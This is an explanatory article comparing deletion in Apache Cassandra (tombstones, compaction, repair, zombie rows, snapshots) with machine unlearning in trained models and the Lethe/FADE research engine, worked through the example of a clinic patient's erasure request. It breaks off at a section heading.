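# Deletion markers and real erasure: Cassandra tombstones compared with machine unlearning

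## What deletion means in a database and in a trained model

Many computer systems delete a record in stages. They hide it from users first and destroy the stored bytes later, sometimes much later and sometimes never. Apache Cassandra, an open-source database that spreads its data over many machines, hides a record by writing a small marker called a tombstone. A related problem in machine learning is removing people's data from a model that has already learned from it, which researchers call machine unlearning. Both kinds of deletion raise legal as well as technical questions, because Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that companies erase their personal data.

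Suppose a clinic has information from a patient's visit in three places. A row in a Cassandra table holds the patient's name, Maria Keller, along with her address and diagnosis. A retrieval store, a database that supplies a language model with passages to use in its answers, holds the text of her visit note and an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the note's meaning. The clinic has also trained a language model on a few thousand notes, including hers. She asks the clinic to delete everything it has on her.

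To delete the row, the clinic has to remove every version of it from every file on every machine that keeps a copy, and from the logs and backups. To delete the embedding, it has to remove the text and the numbers, and deal with the links between her note and similar ones, because many vector databases search by following such links (the structure is called an HNSW graph). Somebody can open the training data file and cut her note out, but that doesn't change the model, whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, have already shifted in response to the note.

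### Three senses of deletion

Logical deletion makes a record invisible to ordinary queries while its bytes remain stored. Physical erasure destroys the bytes, so someone reading the storage directly cannot recover them. Removing residual influence eliminates any effect the record still has on the system's state or outputs. Judging whether that influence is gone requires a baseline, usually the never-inserted reference, which is the system as it would be if the record had never entered it.

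Systems often hide deleted data from queries without erasing it from disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles into the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them with the standard command. Queries for the deleted items returned nothing, so the logical deletion worked. But the index file on disk still held all 500 embeddings, and a call to the underlying software library returned them practically unchanged.

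A server can also destroy every byte of a file and still reveal information about it. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that if the server stores files next to one another, the gap left by a deleted file shows how big it was, and maybe whose it was. They propose a standard called "leave no trace". They compare two runs of the same service, one in which a user provides data and later asks for its deletion, and one in which the user never contacts the service. To meet the standard, the company's memory and everything it sent to outsiders should have the same probability distribution in both runs, or very nearly.

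This test is so strict that the clinic fails it if it passed Keller's note to an insurer, however well it cleans its own disks, because in the other run the insurer never heard of her. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) proposes a looser rule, "deletion-as-control", which exempts any effects the data has already had on other parties. The looser rule is probably closer to what a company can deliver, but the strict one is better for measuring deletion because nobody has to decide which effects had already reached other parties.

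Even the strict rule requires less than people may expect. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a company table with five employees, one of whom wants their salary band deleted. The company blanks the cell, but two colleagues with the same team, title, level and manager are both in band B4, so anyone can guess the missing value. Wiping the old bytes from disk doesn't prevent this. The guess would have been just as easy if the company had never recorded the value, so it is not residual influence. The paper makes the same allowance in one of its deletion targets, which is to reverse only the extra inference that storing the value made possible. A published average that included the employee's salary can be residual influence, because the figure might have been different without it.

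### Why an LSM store never edits a file

Cassandra is a log-structured merge (LSM) store, a type of database that writes every change to new files and merges the files later. LSM stores do this for speed, because changing a record in place means finding it on the disk and rewriting it there, and a busy system would be doing that all over the disk at once. An LSM store collects the changes and writes them in bulk, which turns many small random writes into a few big sequential ones (Bortnikov, Azran and colleagues, *KV-Tandem*, 2024).

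Apache Cassandra's *Storage Engine*, a page of the project's documentation, sets out the path a write takes:

1. Cassandra appends the change to a commit log on disk, which it needs only for recovering from a crash.
2. It puts the same change into a memtable, a sorted buffer in memory.
3. When the memtable reaches its limit, Cassandra flushes it to disk as an SSTable, a sorted file that nothing ever writes to again.
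4. In the background, a process called compaction reads several SSTables, merges them into a new one without the outdated entries, and lets Cassandra remove the old files.

The clinic enters Keller's row in March, and it ends up in file A. In June she moves house, and her new address goes into file B, while A keeps the old one. In September she asks to be deleted, and the clinic deletes her row. Cassandra cannot remove anything from A or B, so it writes a tombstone to file C, a time-stamped record that marks older values under her key as deleted. The disk now holds slightly more data about Keller than it did before her request. A query for her row returns nothing, because the tombstone is newer than the other entries.

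Her data leaves the files only through compaction, and the order of the merges matters. Say the store merges B and C first. The new file leaves out the June address, but it has to keep the tombstone, because A still holds the March row and a query would otherwise find it again. The store can drop the tombstone only after a merge that takes in A as well. Sarkar, Papon and colleagues (2020), in *Lethe*, call the time from writing the tombstone to finishing the last such merge the delete persistence latency, and in a standard LSM store it has no upper limit. (Cassandra also sets a minimum, a grace period that keeps deleted records from coming back from a machine that missed the deletion.)

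Even in a database, deleted data can remain on disk. If the delete arrives while the record is still in the memory buffer, a typical LSM store replaces the record there, so it never reaches an SSTable. But the commit log already contains the record, and keeps it until the database recycles that part of the log. And when a database removes an old file, the operating system usually just marks the space as free, so the bytes can remain until something overwrites them.

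### Why a trained model has no row to delete

An LSM store is slow to erase data, but the data to remove can always be identified, because Keller's row has a key and every entry under that key is hers. A model has no equivalent key to identify what must be removed.

Training goes in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of texts and works out, for each text, how a small change in every weight would alter the model's error on it. That list of numbers is the text's gradient. In the simplest version, the program averages the gradients and moves the weights a little way against the average:

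new weights = old weights − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here α is the step size and g₁ to gₙ are the gradients of the n texts in the batch. Keller's note supplies one of these gradients, which can change every weight in the model, and the program keeps only the result of the sum. Someone who had saved her term could subtract it afterwards, but every later step started from weights that her note had already changed, so the later gradients depend on it too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) therefore concludes that there is no way to cleanly identify and delete one training example from a model's parameters.

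Some recent evidence seems to conflict with this. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They measured how much each weight contributed to memorizing particular sequences and found contributions throughout the model, with peaks in the lower layers. Then they set the most influential weights to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing at most one weight in 50,000 was enough to stop it from reciting any of the 64 memorized sequences in the sample, and its performance on other text barely changed.

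The sequences probably still had no address in the sense that matters for Keller. Changing the same few weights stopped the recital of all 64 texts together, and in the smaller models disabling a single attention head (a component that carries information between positions in a text) was enough. This looks more like a shared mechanism for reciting than like 64 separate records, and switching it off is closer to hiding a row than to erasing one. The test also checked only whether the model, given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a sequence, produced the next 32 exactly.

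How easily a text can be separated from the rest of what a model has learned seems to depend on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times each, so that the models memorized them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switch them off. One of their two methods removed the random strings well and did little damage, but it struggled with the ordinary stories. Across both methods, removing the ordinary stories reduced the models' general ability more than removing the random strings did. These results suggest that the patient number in Keller's note might be removed fairly cleanly, while the rest of the note would be hard to separate from what else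 the model knows about ordinary clinical English.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Nobody can point to the note inside the weights, so researchers define successful unlearning by comparison with retraining. They call the data to be removed the forget set and everything else the retain set. The never-inserted reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Two training runs on the same data give different weights because the starting weights and the order of the texts are random, so the definitions compare probability distributions over models. Under the standard definition, given by Yoon, Jun and No (2026) in *Position*, an unlearning method is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained only on the retain set.

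Unlearning does not require the model to get the forgotten material wrong. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a model that never saw an example may still answer it correctly from what it learned elsewhere. Suppose 60% of models trained with Keller's note correctly complete a sentence about her diagnosis, and 2% of models trained without it do so by guessing a common illness. Unlearning has to reduce the rate from 60% to 2%, but should not reduce it further.

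Exactness is rarely attainable for large models, so most work settles for approximate unlearning. A widely used version borrows two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. For every set S of models, it requires both of these:

P(unlearned in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained in S) + δ

P(retrained in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned in S) + δ

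The definition requires any property of a model to be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small additive allowance δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning, as *SoK* (2026) notes.

Take S to be the set of models that complete the sentence about Keller correctly, and let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, so that e^ε is about 1.105. Retrained models fall in S 2% of the time. Here are three imaginary unlearning methods:

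| Method | Share of its models in S | First inequality | Second inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes too little | 10% | 0.100 ≤ 0.0231, fails | 0.020 ≤ 0.1115, holds |
| Comes close to retraining | 2.2% | 0.022 ≤ 0.0231, holds | 0.020 ≤ 0.0253, holds |
| Always refuses to answer | 0% | 0 ≤ 0.0231, holds | 0.020 ≤ 0.001, fails |

The model in the last row never outputs anything about Keller, and it fails because a model trained without her note would sometimes output the correct diagnosis by chance. The middle method passes only for this one S, but the definition requires it to pass for every S. At ε = 3, the first inequality would allow 40% of the unlearned models to output her diagnosis, so a claim of approximate unlearning means little without the numbers. Yoon and colleagues accept other reasonable measures of closeness, provided the comparison is always with the retrained model.

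### Who is checking

Whether Keller's data is gone also depends on what the person looking for it can get at.

Someone who can only send queries to a database or prompts to a model sees only what the system returns. To this observer, the ChromaDB deletion looked complete. A model's outputs can be misleading in the same way. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. For most of the methods, they recovered much of the supposedly unlearned information by adjusting the models' internal features while the models ran, although the outputs had shown no sign that it remained.

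Someone who can read the disk or the weights has a much better chance of finding traces of a deleted note. On the disk, they can find rows that compaction has not yet removed and embeddings still stored in an index file. With the weights, they can probe and retrain the model as they like, but they cannot prove from the weights alone that it never trained on the note. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with nothing in common can produce the same weights.

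Someone may have kept an earlier copy, such as a backup of the database, a stolen index file, or last year's version of the model. Nothing the clinic does to its live systems changes that copy. Chakraborttii and colleagues reconstructed text from a backup of the index just as well as from the original. Comparing an old copy with the current database also shows exactly which record has been removed. The clinic itself might have kept a copy, which is why Garg and colleagues think that a company cannot, in general, prove to a user that it deleted anything. Encryption is a partial solution. If the clinic encrypted Keller's data before anyone copied it, and then destroys the only key, the old copy is unreadable, as long as the key was not in the same backup.

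## Cassandra: from the delete command to the removal of the data

Cassandra normally stores each row on several machines, called nodes, so that the row survives if one of them fails. Say the clinic stores Keller's row on three nodes and uses a common setting called quorum, under which a read or a write succeeds once two of the three respond. Any two nodes that answer a read must include at least one that accepted the latest write, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 (The Last Pickle's *About Deletes and Tombstones in Cassandra* gives the general rule). A delete counts as a write, so it can succeed while one node is offline, and the offline node still has the row.

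### What the files contain at each step

Everything goes well on node 1. File A comes from Keller's March visit, file B from her June move and file C from her September request, and the merges happen on plausible dates.

| Date | Event | SSTables with Keller's key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Cassandra flushes her new row | A: name, old address, diagnosis |
| 10 June | Cassandra flushes her change of address | A: as before. B: new address |
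| 1 September (day 0) | The clinic deletes the row, and Cassandra flushes the tombstone | A and B: as before. C: tombstone |
| 4 September (day 3) | Compaction merges B and C into D | A: as before. D: tombstone |
| 8 September (day 7) | Compaction merges A and D into E | E: tombstone |
| 11 September (day 10) | The grace period ends | E: tombstone |
| 12 September (day 11) | Compaction rewrites E | None |

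Her address and diagnosis left the SSTables on 8 September, three days before the grace period ended. The grace period applies only to the tombstone. A compaction that reads both the tombstone and the data under it can drop the data immediately, but it has to copy the tombstone into the new file if the tombstone is less than ten days old. The clinic could therefore have removed the diagnosis on the afternoon of 1 September by flushing the memtable and forcing a compaction of the whole table on each node.

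The data can also last much longer than the grace period. If a compaction includes file A but not the file that holds the tombstone, Cassandra copies Keller's row into the new file, because it doesn't look for tombstones outside the files it is merging. Pythian's *Examining the lifecycle of tombstones in Apache Cassandra* warns that the data usually takes longer to disappear than the ten days operators tend to expect.

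The Last Pickle, a consultancy, followed deletion from start to finish on a small table of fruit crates in Cassandra 3.7. The table's three rows took up 127 bytes. After four deletes, queries returned nothing, but the table had grown to 297 bytes in five files. A forced compaction reduced it to one file of 105 bytes, which contained only tombstones. When the consultancy restarted the node more than ten days later, a compaction removed that file too.

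A tool called sstabledump prints the contents of an SSTable as text. For file C, the output would look roughly like this:

```
"partition" : {
  "key" : [ "patient-4471" ],
  "deletion_info" : {
    "marked_deleted" : "2026-09-01T09:30:00.000000Z",
    "local_delete_time" : "2026-09-01T09:30:00Z" }
}
```

Cassandra compares the tombstone's first time with the timestamps of other writes to decide what the tombstone hides, and counts the grace period from the second. The first can come from the application that sent the delete, according to The Last Pickle's *Deletes and Tombstones* (2011), so a wrong clock can make a delete fail. If one machine updates a row and another, whose clock is two seconds slow, deletes it a second later, the tombstone has an earlier timestamp than the update and doesn't hide it.

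The tombstone also contains the key. A clinic that uses patients' names as keys will keep Keller's name on disk as long as it keeps the tombstone.

### What a query returns while the tombstone exists

To answer a query, a node gathers the pieces of the row from its memtable and SSTables and uses the newest entry for each column. If a tombstone and a live value have the same timestamp, the tombstone takes precedence (*Merging, Tombstones, and Shadowing*).

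The node that coordinates the query then merges the replies from the other nodes in the same way. Instaclustr's *Managing Tombstones in Apache Cassandra* explains that nodes have to send their tombstones along with their rows, in case another node missed the delete. If a query on 5 September reaches node 1, which has the tombstone, and a node that has only the June row, it returns nothing because the tombstone is newer.

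Apache Cassandra's official documentation page *Tombstones* contradicts this in one sentence about reads during the grace period: "Cassandra disregards the tombstone and retrieves the object from other ...". If that were true, Keller's row would reappear whenever one node had missed the delete, during the ten days when the tombstone should be hiding it. Elsewhere, the same page says that queries ignore every value older than the tombstone.

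The sentence is almost certainly wrong. DataStax's *How is data deleted?* has nearly the same text but gives the usual rule instead, that the most recent value takes precedence, so a tombstone overrides an older value on another node. The doubtful sentence still appears in another edition from DataStax and in the prerelease version of Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones*. The Apache Software Foundation's source code for version 3.11 is clearer still, because there a node strips tombstones from its reply only after their grace period has ended. The node merges its own files first, so its own old data stays hidden. According to a comment in the code, stripping the tombstones saves bandwidth and keeps queries from failing on tombstones that remain only because compaction is behind.

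So the sentence roughly fits what happens after the grace period, when there is a real danger that deleted data will come back. IBM's *Data Resurrection in DSE and Cassandra*, revised in January 2026, demonstrates this on three nodes. IBM set the grace period to five seconds, stopped one node, deleted a row, waited, and started the node again. The other two nodes still had the tombstone on disk, but a quorum read that included the restarted node could return the deleted row, because after the grace period a tombstone hides old data only on its own node. An open Apache Cassandra bug report, *Purgable tombstones are ignored by read query*, describes the same behaviour.

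### When Cassandra can drop a tombstone

The official documentation gives these conditions, and all of them have to hold:

1. The tombstone is older than the table's gc_grace_seconds setting, which is 864,000 seconds (ten days) by default.
2. A compaction takes in the SSTable that contains the tombstone. Nothing happens on disk at the moment the grace period ends.
3. Every other SSTable with older data for the same partition takes part in the same compaction. (A partition is everything stored under one key, in this case Keller's row.)
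4. If the operator has turned on the only_purge_repaired_tombstones option, a repair, which compares the nodes' copies and sends each node what it lacks, has also covered the data. The option is off by default.

In Keller's case, the merge of 8 September met the third condition by taking in file A. Reading every file to check that condition would be slow, so Cassandra takes a shortcut. In the version 3.11 code from Apache Cassandra, it looks at each SSTable outside the merge that might contain the key. It decides this with a Bloom filter, a compact summary that sometimes gives a false "present" but never a false "absent". For each such file it takes the oldest timestamp of anything in the file, whichever key that belongs to, and it also checks the memtables. It drops the tombstone only if

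time of the tombstone < oldest timestamp found

Suppose another file contains a different patient's record from February, and its filter wrongly indicates that the file contains Keller's key. February is earlier than September, so Cassandra keeps the tombstone even though there is no data left for it to hide. The shortcut wastes some space, but its errors keep tombstones too long rather than remove them too early.

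Cassandra can safely drop a tombstone only if it correctly identifies the files outside the merge, and some releases of versions 4.0 and 4.1 could get this wrong, as reported in *CASSANDRA 18507*. When the disk was too full to merge all the chosen files, Cassandra left out the largest one, but it had already worked out the overlaps as if that file were included. The largest file could easily be the one with the old data, in which case Cassandra dropped the tombstone and the deleted data came back. The developers fixed this in 4.0.10 and 4.1.2.

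### How a deleted row comes back

Now suppose node 3 breaks down on 31 August, the day before the clinic deletes Keller's row.

| Date | Nodes 1 and 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August (day −1) | Row | Row; goes offline |
| 1 September (day 0) | Row and tombstone | Row; offline |
| 8 September (day 7) | Tombstone | Row; offline |
| 12 September (day 11) | Nothing | Row; offline |
| 13 September (day 12) | Nothing | Row; back online |
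| After the next repair | Row | Row |

When a Cassandra node is unavailable, the other nodes save the writes it misses and replay them when it returns. By default they stop saving writes after three hours, and node 3 has been away for 13 days.

On 13 September, a query that reads from two nodes returns Keller's name, address and diagnosis if one of them is node 3, as it is in two of the three possible pairs. Nodes 1 and 2 no longer have any record that the clinic deleted her row, so Cassandra can't distinguish the copy on node 3 from a new row that nodes 1 and 2 never received. The next repair copies it back to them. Cassandra's users call a row like this a zombie.

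Slower compaction wouldn't have helped much. The tombstones would still have been on nodes 1 and 2, but past their grace period, and the result would have been the same as in IBM's test. At that stage IBM recommends running a repair, or lengthening the grace period so that the tombstones count again. Since version 1.2, repair has ignored expired tombstones when comparing nodes (Apache Cassandra's *Repair should exclude gcable tombstones from merkle-tree computation*), but it probably works here anyway. Node 3 has a row where the others seem to have nothing, so repair detects a difference, and the nodes then exchange whole sections of their files, tombstones included. If a compaction removes the tombstones first, the clinic has to delete the row again.

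Starting a new node in place of node 3 is safer than letting node 3 rejoin with its old files. The Last Pickle's *Re-Bootstrapping Without Bootstrapping* (2018) describes how to do this. Since version 4.1, Cassandra can also detect when a node has been down too long. It regularly writes the time to a file. When the node starts, Cassandra compares the time elapsed since the last write with each table's grace period, and aborts startup if the node has been down too long. Apache Cassandra's *CASSANDRA 17180* describes the design. The check is off by default, and operators who don't know about it end up writing their own. Isaac has therefore proposed, on the developers' mailing list, turning it on in one of the configuration files that come with version 6.0.

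Zombies can have other causes. Apache Cassandra's report *Detecting data resurrection during read* mentions a node that, while starting up, lost an SSTable containing a tombstone but kept the data the tombstone covered.

Tables whose rows all expire on a fixed schedule mostly avoid the problem, because the expiry time is part of the row and any node that has the row also has its expiry time. This doesn't help Keller, because the clinic couldn't know in March when she would ask for her data to be deleted.

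### Why repair has a deadline

If node 3 had come back on 5 September and a repair had finished by the 10th, the node would have received the tombstone, and Keller's row would have stayed deleted. The repair has to finish in time because it works through a table in pieces, and if it reaches a piece on day 12, the other nodes may already have dropped the tombstones in it.

The usual advice is to repair every table at least once per grace period, but the schedule also has to allow for how long each repair takes. A repair that is already under way when the clinic deletes a row may miss the new tombstone, which then has to wait for the next repair. If repairs start every P days and take up to D days each, the wait can be as long as P + D days, which must be less than the ten-day grace period. Weekly repairs that take two days meet this limit (7 + 2 = 9), but three-day repairs that start every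 nine days can exceed it (9 + 3 = 12), even though each repair starts and finishes within ten days.

ScyllaDB, which makes a Cassandra-compatible database, argues in *Preventing Data Resurrection with Repair Based Tombstone Garbage Collection* (2022) that correctness shouldn't depend on such a schedule. Repair runs at the lowest priority, so it slows down when the database is busy, and shops may want to put it off during the holiday season. ScyllaDB's alternative is to drop a tombstone, however old, only after a repair has covered it.

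In Keller's case, no repair could cover all three copies of her row while node 3 was offline, so nodes 1 and 2 would have kept their tombstones past day 10. A repair after day 12 would then have copied the tombstone to node 3. In a healthy cluster with daily repairs, tombstones could disappear in a day or two instead of ten, but if nobody runs a repair, they never disappear.

ScyllaDB introduced this repair mode in 2022 as an experimental feature and kept the fixed grace period as the default. A tombstone has to be at least an hour older than the start of the repair, and a compaction still has to follow before it is removed. The mode can therefore seem broken on a test table, as it did to the user who started the forum thread *The tombston_gc={'mode': 'repair'} option doesn't remove tombstones*.

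Cassandra's only_purge_repaired_tombstones option is more cautious, because it purges a tombstone only after both a repair and the end of the grace period. Apache Cassandra's *Repair-aware gc grace period* originally argued for the option on the grounds that the grace period becomes redundant once the database tracks repairs.

Repair can also hinder erasure, whether or not the option is on. After an incremental repair, which processes only data that earlier repairs haven't covered, Cassandra compacts repaired and unrepaired SSTables separately. If the clinic ran one such repair in July and never ran another, files A and B count as repaired and file C doesn't, so compaction never merges C with the other two. Even a forced compaction leaves two files, one for each group (Apache Cassandra's *Size Tiered Compaction Strategy*). Keller's diagnosis stays on disk, hidden but intact, until the clinic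 resumes regular repairs or stops Cassandra and marks all the files as unrepaired.

### How the compaction strategy affects erasure

Each Cassandra table has a compaction strategy that controls which files are merged. The choice of strategy largely determines how long Keller's data stays on disk if nobody intervenes.

Size-tiered compaction, the default, merges files into a bigger one once there are four of similar size (Apache Cassandra's *Size Tiered Compaction Strategy (STCS)*). This erases old data slowly, because the data is usually in a big file and the tombstone in a small new one. Suppose each flush produces a file of 100 MB, and Keller's March row is in a file of 25.6 GB, which is 256 flushes' worth. That file won't be merged until there are three others of its size. If there are none yet, the clinic has to write another 768 flushes of data, which takes more than two years at one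 flush a day.

Leveled compaction is more predictable. It sorts SSTables into levels, each ten times the size of the one before, and above level 0 no two files in the same level cover the same keys. When it moves a file to the next level, it merges that file with every overlapping file there (Apache Cassandra's *Leveled Compaction Strategy*). A tombstone therefore moves through the levels until it reaches the data it deletes (Instaclustr). If Keller's row is in level 3, her tombstone starts in level 0 and reaches the row on its third move. This strategy requires a lot of extra rewriting, and the tombstone still moves only as new writes arrive.

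Time-window compaction is the worst choice for a request like Keller's. It groups files by when Cassandra wrote them, for example by day, merges each day's files into one, and then doesn't merge that file again (Apache Cassandra's *Time Window Compaction Strategy (TWCS)*). It therefore never merges a row from March with a tombstone from September. The strategy is meant for data that expires on schedule, such as sensor readings kept for 90 days, because Cassandra can delete a whole file once everything in it has expired. One of its options, unsafe_aggressive_sstable_expiration, skips the check for older data in other files, which can bring deleted data back.

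Apache Cassandra's *Compaction overview* now recommends unified compaction, a newer strategy, for most new tables. Operators can tune it to behave more like size-tiered or leveled compaction, so how quickly it erases data depends on the settings.

Cassandra also compacts a single SSTable when it estimates that more than 20% of the contents are removable tombstones. This removes old tombstones, but it can't remove Keller's row from a different file.

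None of these strategies guarantees a date by which deleted data will be gone, though a research system called Lethe is designed to do so. An operator who has a deadline can run `nodetool compact`, which merges all of a table's SSTables. This takes a lot of free disk space, and with the size-tiered strategy it can leave one very large file. There may be no file of similar size to merge it with, so data deleted later can remain on disk. Cassandra 3.10 and later also have `nodetool garbagecollect`, which works in smaller steps and checks overlapping files for tombstones. It needs less disk space but takes longer.

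### Copies that compaction doesn't reach

Compaction removes only files that the database is using, and these stay on disk until every query still reading them has finished, which normally isn't long. It doesn't remove backups, which can last for years.

A Cassandra snapshot is a set of hard links, which are additional names for the same file on disk (Apache Cassandra's *Backups*). The operating system frees a file's space only when all of its names have been removed. If the clinic took a snapshot in August, compaction can remove files A and B from the table in September, but the snapshot still links to them, so their data stays on disk. A snapshot takes up almost no extra space at first, so it is easy to forget.

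By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot of a table before dropping it, according to Apache Cassandra's backup documentation, although DataStax describes dropping a table as immediate deletion. If the clinic drops its patients table to erase all the data, the snapshot still holds a copy. The operator has to clear these automatic snapshots by hand, according to AxonOps' *Backup Procedures*.

Incremental backups are off by default. When they are on, Cassandra makes a hard link to every SSTable it flushes, but not to the merged ones compaction produces (DataStax's *Enabling incremental backups*). The backup folder would therefore contain A, B and C, with Keller's data in its original form. Nothing clears this folder automatically either.

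Backups can also cause zombies. If the clinic restores A and B from the August snapshot after the tombstone is gone, Keller's deleted data comes back. To prevent this, the clinic needs to keep a separate list of its deletions and repeat them after every restore.

### Looking for a deleted key

An operator can check the SSTables directly after flushing the memtable, which writes recent changes to a file. `nodetool getsstables` lists the SSTables that contain a given key (DataStax's *nodetool getsstables*), and `sstabledump -k` prints what a file has under that key (AxonOps' *SSTable Tools*). For Keller's key, each file shows either her details or only a tombstone like the one in file C. If one file has only the tombstone but another still has her details, the data is hidden but not yet erased. `sstableexpiredblockers` shows which SSTables are preventing Cassandra from dropping expired ones.

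The clinic has to do this on all three nodes. A check on 12 September would have found no trace of the row on nodes 1 and 2, but node 3 returned the next day with all of it. The clinic also has to check the snapshot and backup folders, where it can run sstabledump directly on the files.

These tools read only SSTables, not the commit log or the disk space freed when files were removed. To check that freed space, the clinic would have to read the raw disk. If it encrypted the files from the start, it could destroy the key instead, but if the whole table shares one key, this would also make every other patient's data unreadable.

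## Lethe: a deadline for physical erasure

The clinic can't give Keller a date by which her diagnosis will be gone from Cassandra's files unless it forces a compaction by hand. Lethe, a research storage engine that Sarkar and colleagues built at Boston University, adds such a deadline to an LSM store. The operator chooses a limit, say 30 days, and the engine schedules its merges so that, within that time, every tombstone is merged with all the older data it deletes.

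### Why ordinary stores have no upper limit

In a leveled tree, such as the one Cassandra's leveled compaction builds, Keller's tombstone moves down only as new writes fill the levels. The store can drop it only at the last level, where no older data lies beneath it.

Levels fill mainly because of new keys. An update adds little to the size of the tree because it replaces an older version of the same record during a merge.

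Sarkar and colleagues describe two workloads in which a tombstone may never reach the bottom level. In the first, most writes update records that are already in the upper levels. If the clinic's staff keep editing the same few hundred current patients, the new versions replace the old ones there, the levels hardly grow, and nothing pushes Keller's tombstone down. In the second, an application keeps inserting records and deleting them soon afterwards, which has much the same effect.

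Even when a level is full, many engines move only one file down at a time, often the one that overlaps least with the level below, because merging it takes the least work. They can pass over the file with Keller's tombstone repeatedly. The developers of RocksDB, the open-source engine from Facebook (now Meta) on which Lethe is based, noticed that old data can also stay in the tree "for a really long time" if nobody writes to the deleted range of keys again.

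### Estimating the delay

For a leveled tree, Sarkar and colleagues estimate the delete persistence latency as

T^(L−1) × P × B / I

- T is the size ratio between one level and the next.
- L is the number of levels on disk.
- P is the number of disk pages that fit in the memory buffer.
- B is the number of entries in a page.
- I is the number of new, unique keys that arrive each second.

P × B is the number of entries in a full buffer. Multiplying it by T^(L−1) gives the capacity of the second-to-last level, so the formula gives roughly the time new data takes to fill that level and push its contents into the last one.

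With the paper's reference values (T = 10, P = 512, B = 4 and I = 1,024), the buffer fills every two seconds. In a tiered tree, the kind that size-tiered compaction builds, the exponent is L instead of L − 1, so the wait is ten times as long.

| Levels on disk | Capacity of the last level, with 1 KB entries | Leveled tree | Tiered tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 GB | 200 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 200 GB | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
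| 7 | 20 TB | 23 days | 231 days |

(The paper also lists a 16 MB buffer, although 512 pages of four 1 KB entries come to only 2 MB. With 16 MB, every wait in the table would be eight times as long.)

These figures are for a system that gains 88 million records a day. A small, quiet database can keep deleted data longer. For example, a clinic that adds 1,000 rows a day would wait about 205 days with the same buffer and only three levels.

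Sarkar and colleagues call this the worst-case time, but it makes more sense as a rough estimate for a store that grows steadily. The formula leaves out constant factors, and the actual time under the two workloads above can exceed it by any amount.

### How Lethe meets the deadline

Lethe's method for scheduling merges is called FADE, short for "fast deletion". It divides the deadline D among the levels. Each level has a time limit T times as long as the limit of the level above, and the limits add up to D:

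d₁ + d₂ + … + d_(L−1) = D, with dᵢ = T × dᵢ₋₁

d₁ = D × (T − 1) / (T^(L−1) − 1)

The last level needs no limit, because the engine drops the tombstone on arrival there. Suppose the clinic keeps its patients table in Lethe, in a tree with four levels on disk and T = 10, and sets a deadline of 30 days. The clinic deletes Keller's row at 09:30 on 1 September.

| Level | Time limit | Latest time for the tombstone to leave |
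|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 days | 1 September, about 16:00 |
| 2 | 2.7 days | 4 September, about 08:50 |
| 3 | 27 days | 1 October, 09:30 |

FADE measures a tombstone's age from the delete, so a tombstone that leaves level 1 early can stay in level 2 that much longer.

Dividing the 30 days equally among the levels would also meet the deadline, but it would take more work. Levels fill up and send files down anyway, so many tombstones move down before their limit expires. FADE has to force a merge only for the remaining files, and the lower levels take longer to work through because they hold many more files.

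Sarkar and colleagues made this precise in a simple model. Each time the buffer fills, every c hours, one randomly chosen file moves down from each level. If level i has fᵢ files, the chance that a particular file is still there when its limit expires is about

e^(−dᵢ / (c × fᵢ))

They then found that the expected number of forced merges is lowest when dᵢ / fᵢ is the same in every level. Since each level has T times as many files as the one above, the limits should also grow by a factor of T from each level to the next.

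Suppose the buffer fills once an hour, the three levels have 10, 100 and 1,000 files, and 1, 10 and 100 of those files, respectively, contain tombstones of the same age. Under FADE's time limits, about 52% of the tombstone files in each level are still there when that level's limit expires, so FADE forces about 58 merges. With a limit of ten days for each level, it would force about 80, nearly all in level 3. Real workloads are less regular than this model, which could change the number of forced merges but not the deadline.

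FADE needs only two facts about each file: the age of its oldest tombstone and roughly how many entries its tombstones delete. RocksDB already stores most of this. If any file has passed its limit, FADE merges that file first, even if its level is half empty. If files in several levels are overdue, it starts with the smallest level. When nothing is overdue but a level is full, the engine can choose the file that takes the least work to merge, or the one whose tombstones delete the most data.

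The guarantee holds because a leveled tree keeps any older version of Keller's row in a lower level than her tombstone, or in the same merge. Each merge takes in every overlapping file in the next level, so the tombstone removes any older version it meets on the way down, and none are left by the time it reaches the last level.

*Acheron* (Zhu, Sarkar and Athanassoulis, 2023) presents an animated simulation of FADE that anyone can run. It shows the same stream of writes under FADE and two ordinary ways of choosing files. Files with overdue tombstones turn black under the ordinary methods but never under FADE. Because the simulation follows FADE's rules, it is a good way to understand the method but adds little evidence that FADE works in a real database.

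The deadline can slip a little. Lethe checks for overdue files only after it flushes the memory buffer, and it has no timer to trigger a flush. At 1,000 rows a day, the clinic's buffer of 2,048 entries would take about two days to fill, so the clinic should set the deadline to 28 days if it needs 30. If writing stopped, the checks would stop too. The merges also need enough spare disk capacity to finish on time.

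Deleted data can also remain in the write-ahead log, which Cassandra calls the commit log. Most systems clear this log far more often than once a month. For those that don't, Lethe copies the live records from old logs into a new one and discards the rest.

### What the deadline costs

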